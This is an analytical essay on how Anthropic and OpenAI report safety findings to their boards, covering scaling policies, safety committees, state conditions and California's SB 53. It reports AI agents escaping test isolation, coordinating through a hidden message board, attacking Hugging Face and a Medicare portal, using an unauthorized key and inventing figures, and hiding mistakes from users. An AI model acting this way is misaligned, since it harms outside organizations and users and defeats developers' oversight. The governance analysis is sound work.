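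The policy requires at least this much, and executives may tell directors far more in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the company reviews a model before staff start using it internally. The trustees might also hear of the September finding at a briefing, because their briefings must cover tests of what models can do. The policy does not guarantee the board such briefings, though a board can demand them at its own meetings.

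### What the trustees can do with late news

The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust is supposed to have five independent trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies the chair as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health.

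If the trustees learned in February about the September finding, they could ask for an outside review. The reviewer would see almost the whole Risk Report and could publish criticism of it and of Anthropic's conduct. But the company only asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, and a careful review can take longer. METR's review of the August report's section on automated research appeared on November 5, more than two months after the report.

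The trustees could also replace directors, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive, but removing directors would be unfair if executives had withheld information from them too. The trustees can halt a release themselves only by refusing to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

A trustee also has to recognize that a finding matters. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, trustees might not ask about a finding that appears in the fourth paragraph of a briefing.

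Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating and governance committee. The company used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, where she helps oversee how the board governs itself. Reuters also reports that once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election at a time. That could slow trustees who wanted to change the board through elections.

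### The pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required the company to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready.

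In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its unconditional promise to stop developing a dangerous model. The company would no longer stop if a competitor had already released a model that was as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

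Anthropic retained a narrower promise. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accused the company of breaking promises that people had relied on, though he gave it credit for announcing the change openly. Holden Karnofsky, who wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments, had argued for the change. He thought specific commitments had been a mistake and that public goals would work better.

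On February 10, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it liked. A critic could reasonably say that Anthropic loosened the rule just as it was about to constrain the company. The argument about competitors might still be correct, but the people making it would have had to carry out the pause.

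The policy's amendment rule offers little protection against this. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Trustees who object to a change can replace directors but can't veto it.

Removing the pledge weakened the effect of a warning to the board. Under the old policy, a director who learned that a model had crossed a threshold could ask why the company hadn't stopped, whereas now the director has to argue about competitors, benefits and the strength of the safeguards. But the old pledge also gave executives a reason to find that no model had crossed a threshold, because admitting that one had could stop the business. OpenAI's AGI clause created a similar bias by making money depend on a finding. With the pledge gone, Anthropic's executives have less to lose from an honest report and may be more willing to write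 one.

Anthropic later paused some releases without the pledge. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay. The policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks it should, but it also lets the company end a voluntary pause, and the directors would have no rule to hold executives to if it did.

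### Breaches, and who can enforce the policy

Anthropic has admitted to breaking the policy in small ways. In October 2024, after a year under the first version, Anthropic listed four shortfalls:

- It finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.
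- Tests in one area weren't designed to show that a model was far enough below a danger level, although the policy asked for a safety margin.

The company judged that all four posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic said an internal report had disclosed the problem and that the company had begun tracking such gaps. In its public account, Anthropic doesn't say how or when the board heard about any of the four.

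In three of the four cases, the remedy included changing the policy. For example, after missing the three-month deadline by three days, the company extended the interval to six months. It had a decent reason, since rushing makes tests worse, but being able to extend its own deadlines also makes the company less likely to miss them again.

A dispute in May 2025 shows how amending a policy can make a broken promise outdated. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that in 2023 the company had promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth level. The company answered that the 2023 policy was outdated.

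The record supports both sides. According to the changelog attached to the policy, the company dropped this commitment in the version of March 31, 2025, before the release, so the release didn't breach the policy then in force. But in its website summary of that version, Anthropic mentioned only a new promise to reconsider its thresholds after each upgrade of its safeguards. Readers would have had to open the longer documents to learn that the company had dropped the earlier commitment.

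The board can enforce the policy by dismissing an executive who conceals a finding. The policy itself commits Anthropic only to "appropriate and proportional corrective action" after a confirmed complaint, and the company decides what that means. An outside firm must check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Employees may be better placed to notice an omission from the Risk Report. Until July 2026, the policy entitled all staff with ordinary clearance to the full report. Version 3.4 guarantees it to only 200 people, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Mowshowitz reads the offering document as showing a workforce of about 5,300, so fewer than 4% of employees are guaranteed the full report. Anthropic explained that some information is too sensitive to share widely as the company grows. That concern is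 fair, but the change also leaves fewer people who could tell a director about an omission.

Outsiders have even less power. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic says it handles statutory requirements in separate documents. A member of the public who thinks executives misled the trust can complain but would struggle to get a court to enforce the policy.

### The break-ins during tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during security tests that staff had configured wrongly. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the tests dated back to April and that the models included Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

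These incidents are a hard case for the policy because it has no separate requirement to report incidents. Executives would have had to notify the board promptly if an employee had complained of a breach of the policy and the company had confirmed both the breach and a material safety risk. But a badly configured test isn't obviously a breach. If it only departs from safeguards that an earlier Risk Report described, the company can generally wait until the next report to mention it.

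The August Risk Report lists sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) among the safeguards for training and tests. The policy by itself would have allowed Anthropic to first tell directors about an April break-in when it gave them that report, after it had told the public in July. The trustees might have heard earlier at a briefing, but Anthropic had no formal duty to brief them until April 29.

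None of this shows that executives were slow to tell the directors. To judge that, a trustee would need to know when staff discovered each break-in and when the board heard of it. The policy doesn't require the company to publish either date. The company could fix this by adding a clause that requires the scaling officer to tell every outside director and trustee within 24 hours of discovering that a model had entered someone else's systems.

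### The research threshold and the share sale

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the one most likely to test its reporting terms. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI advances as much in one year as it would have in two at the earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

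METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup falls just short of the threshold, but its confidence interval extends above it, so an executive could honestly report that the threshold had been crossed or that it hadn't. In July 2026 Anthropic also narrowed the definition, so AI could greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold if other factors kept overall progress steady.

The company has a large commercial interest in this research. Mowshowitz read its offering document as saying that the business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without such AI. Executives therefore have a reason to describe their progress more enthusiastically to investors than in a document that could require them to slow down.

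The risk of a lawsuit over a misleading offering document makes that harder. The filing has more than 90 pages of risk factors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. Rijo (2026) reported on November 3, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, that an amended version added text on AI safety.

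Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a claim that the filing's wording on the research threshold also changed, from saying the company "may imminently meet" it to saying that it "has met" it, by November 10 at the latest. The article cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its shares began trading. This evidence is weak because an AI wrote the Swedish article from other people's accounts, though a human editor was responsible for reviewing it.

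If the claim is right, the policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model. The promise to delay would also apply if Anthropic were clearly ahead of its competitors. But the policy sets no deadline for executives to tell the board that a model has crossed the threshold. The share sale may have done more to inform the directors, because a majority of them must sign a registration statement. This safeguard is imperfect because companies often have an executive sign amendments on the directors' behalf.

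### Other developers' frameworks

GovAI counts 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the plan for dealing with a dangerous model went to internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, for approval. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a leadership team decided whether to develop or release a model. xAI's August 2025 framework proposed a named "risk owner" for each area of danger, such as cyberattacks.

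Those provisions put managers in charge but don't require any of them to tell a director. Because xAI has risk owners, though, a board investigating a missed warning about cyberattacks would know whom to question first. Anthropic's policy doesn't always make that clear. Anthropic names two executives who must send the board its Risk Reports, but says only that "we" will notify the board of a confirmed breach of the policy.

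## OpenAI since 2024: the safety committee and the agent incidents of 2026

In May 2024, six months after Sam Altman's removal and return, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to oversee the safety of its models. The Irish Times reported that its members were Altman, three outside directors and five employees, which gave Altman and people who worked for him six of the nine seats.

Sutskever and his deputy, Jan Leike, had left that month, and OpenAI had dissolved the team they ran, which studied the long-term dangers of superhuman AI. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling" to get computing power. OpenAI gave the committee 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards and report to the full board. With so many staff present, the outside directors could question people who knew the models well. But an employee who thought Altman was rushing a launch would have had to tell the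 committee in front of him.

In September 2024, OpenAI turned the group into a committee of outside directors, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo, who had earlier learned about a safety review from an executive's screenshots, stayed on. OpenAI said that its executives would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. The power to delay a release gave directors a milder option than dismissing Altman, as the board had done in 2023.

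Kolter testified at the Musk trial on May 12, 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said it had held up models many other times by asking for more data before its final review, and that he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit by staff of two advocacy groups that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, called this encouraging but noted that outsiders don't know when or why the committee used its powers. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they would fight.

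### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI wanted the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it restructured in October 2025, and both attached conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains California's conditions, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contains Delaware's.

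The two sets of conditions largely match. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and oversees the commercial company. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and he has the right to see what the company's directors see.

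| Right | What it covers | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's attendance | Every meeting of the company's board and its committees | Executives' own meetings, where findings arrive first |
| Chair's information | Whatever the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety and security | Anything executives keep from those directors |
| Committee's approval (California) | The company's actions on safety and security | Which actions count |
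| Committee's power to halt | Releases of models and AI systems | How the committee learns that it should halt one |
| Nonprofit's access | Research, models and staff that it reasonably needs | What to ask for |

The condition entitles Kolter, the committee's chair, only to information that executives give the company's directors. If executives tell the directors about a break-in, they must tell him too, but the condition doesn't require them to tell the directors in the first place. It doesn't specify which executives must report, which events they must report or by when. It also covers only the chair, so the committee's other members depend on him or on what they hear as directors.

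The nonprofit's access to research and staff may be more useful. Under the California agreement, if the nonprofit and the company disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this to have its own expert review test results every week without waiting for an executive to report. But as of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to support its oversight of the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

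The two boards also have nearly the same members. The nonprofit had ten directors in September 2026, and all of them except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. This makes it easy to tell both boards at once, but the nonprofit's board can hardly offer a second opinion on the company board's decisions. The attorneys general had required OpenAI to have another director who served only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026, but the two directors it added in July joined both boards.

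California can enforce its agreement with OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's consent. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI has to give the office "timely information about its operations" for these meetings. It must also notify the office before materially changing the safety committee's authority. Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant governance changes and represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

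Under these terms, if the company's directors received a safety report and Kolter didn't, a lawyer could prove the breach by comparing their emails. If executives told nobody, California would have to make the harder argument that they had deprived the committee of the "effective approval right" the agreement promises, or rely on its general powers over charities. The agreement sets no fine and does not let the attorney general remove anyone.

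Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) pointed to unanswered questions about the deal's safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to a request for details about how it would keep the nonprofit independent.

### From the advisory group to the committee

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. Testers take their results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff. The group judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. Altman or an executive he designates makes the decision. The safety committee can review that decision and ask for reports, and the board can reverse it.

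Everyone who handles a finding before it reaches the committee works for Altman. The framework lets the committee see the process, but it does not require a named person to report a finding to the committee within a set number of days. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee does most of its work at a final review before release. That is a sensible time to check products, but a research model that OpenAI never plans to release may not get a final review.

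A finding also enters this process only if somebody sees it as a question about what a model can do. If an AI model crashes a server, the staff on duty may see only a broken server and call the security team to fix it, and the Safety Advisory Group may never hear about it.

The framework was out of date by 2026. OpenAI had last revised it in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not mention that there were now two OpenAI organizations or that the committee could order safeguards. It also did not specify safeguards for models at the "critical" level, the highest in the framework. OpenAI had planned to write these before any model reached that level, but had not done so when it designated its new model Astra as critical in cyberattack ability on September 1, 2026. The committee therefore had no standard in the policy for checking Astra's safeguards.

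OpenAI had acknowledged part of the problem two weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework. Not For Private Gain credited the company for this but objected that the policy was supposed to be ready before the danger arrived.

OpenAI had published a second document in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new laws in California and Europe. According to Not For Private Gain, it leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's role in judging thresholds and mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. The internal chain of reporting is therefore in the first document, which OpenAI can change with less legal risk.

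### Warnings before the attack

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself, often over many steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs for weeks that they were not.

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried a *New York Times* report, describes an even earlier complaint. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The *Times* saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported, but the claim that OpenAI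 added no new security measures afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously.

Their concern was general, and a busy executive could have taken it for an ordinary disagreement about how much checking is enough. It looks much more serious now. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It had also deliberately removed other safeguards to measure what the models could do at full strength. That is a fair reason to switch off a filter that blocks hacking, but not to go without monitoring, which wouldn't have lowered the score.

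The executives' reported answer also shows a gap in the attorneys general's conditions. The company's directors may not put stockholders' profits ahead of the mission on a safety question, but most executives aren't directors, so the rule doesn't bind them. An executive who weighed monitoring against a launch date was doing what the directors are forbidden to do. The safety committee could have overruled that choice if someone had told its members about it.

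OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May 12, the day Kolter testified about his committee's powers. During a training run, an agent left a note in an internal OpenAI software store, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents began leaving notes there too, using the store as a message board. The table combines OpenAI's dates with press reports.

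| Date in 2026 | Event | Who is known to have learned of it then |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees warn about monitoring | Top executives |
| May 25–26 | Staff discover agents exchanging messages; an agent reaches the internet | An internal team |
| June 27 | A security alert leads to the message board | Responders and on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the software store | The security team and the leaders of its response |
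| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | The security team, then executives |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | The safety committee, by this date at the latest |

The earliest clear warning came around May 26, when an internal team noticed the models getting onto the internet, Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. This loss of a safeguard was a safety development that matters to a board, although nobody had yet been hurt.

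An alert followed a month later, on June 27. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that responders traced suspicious activity to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face began exactly two weeks later.

After the July 4 crash, the security team closed one of the holes the agents had used and rebuilt the software store, which wiped the message board. OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests. By July 8 the agents had built a new board and got back onto the internet. OpenAI said the leaders of the July 5 response had not known about the message board or what the agents' messages meant. But one team had seen the messages in May, and the June responders had traced an alert to the same board only eight days before. Apparently neither group passed this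 on to the colleagues who needed it.

A strict duty on executives might not have solved the problem, because executives can report only what they know, and OpenAI has not shown that the May finding reached them. A duty on whoever runs a test would have worked better. If that person had been obliged to tell Kolter within a day whenever an agent escaped from a closed test, Kolter would have heard by May 27, 45 days before the attack. He might not have grasped what it meant, since OpenAI's own staff didn't, but he could have asked why the tests were still running.

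OpenAI has accepted some of this criticism. It wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but added that this was clear only in hindsight. It said it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and handled the earlier events. Hindsight does explain part of the failure, since a single note about a missing file looks harmless. But an agent on the internet during a supposedly offline test does not look harmless, and two groups of staff had reason to worry before July.

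### What the committee heard, and when

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had taken any of its data. OpenAI's security team connected the break-in to the agents only on July 20, after another alert and the discovery of stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*.

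OpenAI has since described some reporting to its executives and its safety committee. It wrote in its technical report that the teams working on the response "reported regularly throughout the incident response to executive leadership". In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the safety committee on the new controls on its systems and their effects. It later promised to go over the results of its review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

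These statements show that the committee was involved by July 21, a day after OpenAI made the connection. If its first briefing was on July 20, OpenAI informed it quickly. But the briefings OpenAI described were about repairs, so a director could hear every week how the new controls were slowing research without learning that on-call staff had let the test continue on June 27.

OpenAI's public timeline has 16 entries, from May 12 to July 19, covering what the agents did and what the security systems detected. None records when anyone told Altman, the committee or either board. One can infer that Altman knew by the time of the announcement, but not whether he had heard of the June alert. Not For Private Gain, which published its audit after OpenAI's technical report, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. It asked OpenAI to disclose how the company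 had kept the committee informed as staff discovered each one.

It is hardest to establish what the boards knew and when. On July 21, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it also announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the banks Nubank and BNY, were joining both of its boards. Somebody should have told the two men what they would be responsible for before they joined, and a dated note of that conversation would be useful evidence of what the existing directors knew.

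Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report left out the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's blog post did include extracts from the agents' reasoning, such as one agent's doubts about whether it was allowed to attack Hugging Face, so readers know more about why an agent went ahead than about why the on-call staff did.

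### The pauses

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on July 20. By July 23 it had shut down the known versions of the research model that did most of the damage, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

Astra caused a second round of pauses in August. OpenAI had decided that Astra might be able to carry out critical-level cyberattacks, and it required stricter security for any work on the model. On August 18 it said that a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs would stay paused until they met the new standard. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

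It is unclear whether the committee or executives made these decisions. The committee can order such measures and was receiving briefings at the time. But executives can also pause work without it, and Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI in September to disclose when the committee had used its authority. The difference matters because executives can end a pause they chose themselves when the launch schedule gets tight.

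The research model also shows that the power to halt releases is poorly suited to this kind of danger. OpenAI said that it had never intended to release the model, and only a small number of staff used it, so halting its release would have had no effect. The committee needed its broader authority to require safeguards during development, which it could use only if it knew that the model was getting out.

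### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later.

OpenAI learned of the access too late for any duty to report what it knew to have helped in June, so the question for directors is what happened in August. On July 28 OpenAI had announced that its review had so far found no other activity as severe or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. That may still have been true after the Medicare discovery, because getting into one portal is not the same as taking over a company's servers. But a director reassured by the July statement needed to hear about the access to a government health system before judging how much the agents had done.

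The attorneys general's conditions set no deadline for executives to report a discovery. If executives told the company's directors in August, they also had to tell Kolter, the committee's chair. But waiting until September 10 to tell any of them would not have breached his right to information. A duty to correct earlier reports would close this gap by requiring whoever briefed the committee in July to update it as soon as a new discovery made that briefing incomplete.

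### Six or twelve business days

In mid-September, OpenAI adopted a process for publicly disclosing cases in which its models act against their users' or developers' intentions, with time limits of six or twelve business days. Financial Express reported that OpenAI had originally planned to publish cases less often, in batches. It now promised to publish even before it had fully fixed the behavior. Altman said he wanted a "great culture of transparent reporting".

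Each report is supposed to cover:

- what happened and whether it did any harm
- how OpenAI discovered it and how far it investigated
- what OpenAI thinks it means, and which questions remain open
- what OpenAI is doing about it

The first batch contained six cases, which The Irish Times also covered in *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). In one, a model that could not find earnings figures for a California county used someone else's access key without permission, then invented the figures. In another, models in training added instructions to their own summaries to hide mistakes from the user. OpenAI discovered this behavior on July 9, two days before the attack on Hugging Face.

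The message board was one of the six cases, with a discovery date of May 25. A limit of twelve business days from that date would have required OpenAI to publish the case by June 10, a month before the attack. Hugging Face and every member of the safety committee could then have read about it. OpenAI published it after almost four months, and took five months to publish the oldest case, from April 16.

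But the process, as Financial Express described it, is a promise to the public. The listed contents of a report do not include who inside OpenAI knew of the incident or when they told a director, and an executive could publish on time without briefing the committee first. The deadline should still help, because few executives would want their directors to learn of an incident from a journalist. It would help more if every report had to include a line giving the date the committee heard of the incident, which the attorneys general could check.

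The process also depends on staff classifying events correctly. OpenAI admitted that it first treated the July attack mainly as a "security issue". Staff who file an event under security may not recognize it as misbehavior by a model, and the deadline for disclosing misbehavior might then never be triggered. The June 27 alert came from a security tool and went to security responders, so staff could easily have treated it only as a security event.

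### Consequences so far

Sabin reported in late August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the attack. Other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its documents. The subpoena may be the most useful response for learning who told whom, because it can require OpenAI to hand over emails between staff and executives, which stockholders of a Delaware company now struggle to get. It can also cover any material OpenAI gave the safety committee in June.

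Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full records of what the agents did and to put $100 million worth of computing power into defenses for Hugging Face's users. The records would help researchers understand the agents but would not show what any executive knew.

The delays probably cost OpenAI money. It postponed Astra, and in September Altman said that the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he told *Fortune*, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Putting off the sale hurt waiting investors as well as executives, so it was a poorly aimed penalty for whoever had brushed off the two employees.

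In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) called for OpenAI to replace its management and for the board to be held liable if it did nothing, which he expected. Holding the board liable would be hard under Delaware law, because OpenAI's directors can point to a safety committee that had delayed releases, and the emailed warnings that have become public went to executives. Those emails would better support a claim against the executives who received them, though that claim would also require proof of bad faith.

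None of these consequences penalized an individual executive, but OpenAI did dismiss three safety researchers, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The committee can stop a model, but the attorneys general's conditions do not let it dismiss someone who failed to tell it about a model. The company's board has that power. Altman has a seat on the board, while Kolter can only observe.

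## Statutes and codes: what reaches directors by law

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face, but nothing guaranteed that a director would see the message. If an employee sends the same warning through the anonymous channel that California law requires, the company must share it with its directors.

That law is SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mostly covers what AI developers must publish or send to the state. The requirement to tell directors is a single sentence in the part that protects whistleblowers. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

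### Who can report, and about what

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only large developers, whose revenue including affiliates passed $500 million in the previous year, have to run an anonymous reporting channel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are well above that threshold. A startup below it would not need a channel, even if its model were dangerous.

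The channel is for "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a model tester and probably a head of research, but not a contractor or a sales manager. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, so it is much less useful for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

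A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does at least one of these things:

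- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The employee only has to believe in good faith that the information shows such a danger, but a general worry that safeguards are weakening may not be specific enough. Reporting a violation is often easier, because a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. An employee who sees managers skip a test promised in the framework can report that without having to argue that lives are at risk.

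### An anonymous report's path to the board

The company must update the person who made the report every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

Suppose a developer's directors review staff reports on January 5. On January 11, a tester reports anonymously that a coding model staff use daily has been disguising its actions to evade the company's monitoring software, and that the manager in charge has decided to tolerate this.

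| Deadline | What the company owes | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | Report of a critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| February 11 to June 11 | Five monthly updates | The tester |
| June 30 | Quarterly sharing of reports and responses | Officers and directors |

The January deadline applies if the tester's report counts as the discovery of a critical safety incident. Most kinds of incident qualify only if they involve death, injury or a realized catastrophe. But a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can qualify even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

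The June deadline assumes that "quarter" means a calendar quarter. The company shared reports on January 5, which met the requirement for January through March, so it can wait until the end of June to share more. The directors would then hear 170 days after the tester's report and about five months after the state did. If they reviewed reports every three months instead, they would see this one in early April. SB 53 does not define "quarter", and a court might require the shorter gap.

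Either wait could be too long. If an OpenAI employee had reported the agents' message board through such a channel on May 26, 2026, after the directors had reviewed that quarter's reports, the company could have waited until September 30 to show them the new report, but the agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

A company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. But SB 53 does not forbid sharing it, and an accused chief executive could ask to see it. The tester's main protection would then be anonymity, which would protect little if only four people ran the test.

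It can also be unclear which directors must receive the reports. SB 53 refers to the directors of "the large frontier developer". If the legal developer is a subsidiary, the parent company could argue that telling the subsidiary's directors is enough, even if all of those directors are executives. The attorneys general's conditions reduce this problem at OpenAI, because a report that reaches the commercial company's directors must also reach Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee.

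### Retaliation and penalties

A developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing a danger or violation to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It also may not use a contract or company policy to prevent these disclosures. To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows the danger or violation. This is a higher standard than the good faith required to use the anonymous channel.

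The list of protected recipients does not name directors or journalists. A board has authority over everyone in the company, but one director acting alone usually has none. A tester who phones the chair of the safety committee would therefore be relying on a court to read "a person with authority" broadly enough to include the chair.

A tester who sues over a dismissal must show that the report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary protection while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

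The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a banned false statement or breaks its own framework. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The penalty applies only to the transparency rules. It does not cover the duty to share staff reports with directors, because legislators put that duty in California's Labor Code.

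An employee could sue if the company failed to share the report with its directors, but would have trouble finding out. The monthly updates the employee receives must cover the investigation and the company's response, but need not cover whether any director saw the report.

A company can expose itself to the larger penalty, perhaps by accident, through what it writes in its published framework, which must describe the internal governance practices it uses to carry out its safety procedures. If the framework says that the head of testing briefs a board committee every month, skipping a briefing violates it and can cost the company $1 million. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave the sentence out. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their older safety policies separate from the documents they wrote for the new laws, so the attorney general may be unable to enforce the reporting lines in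 the older policies.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can do this. The European Commission notes that the chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies.

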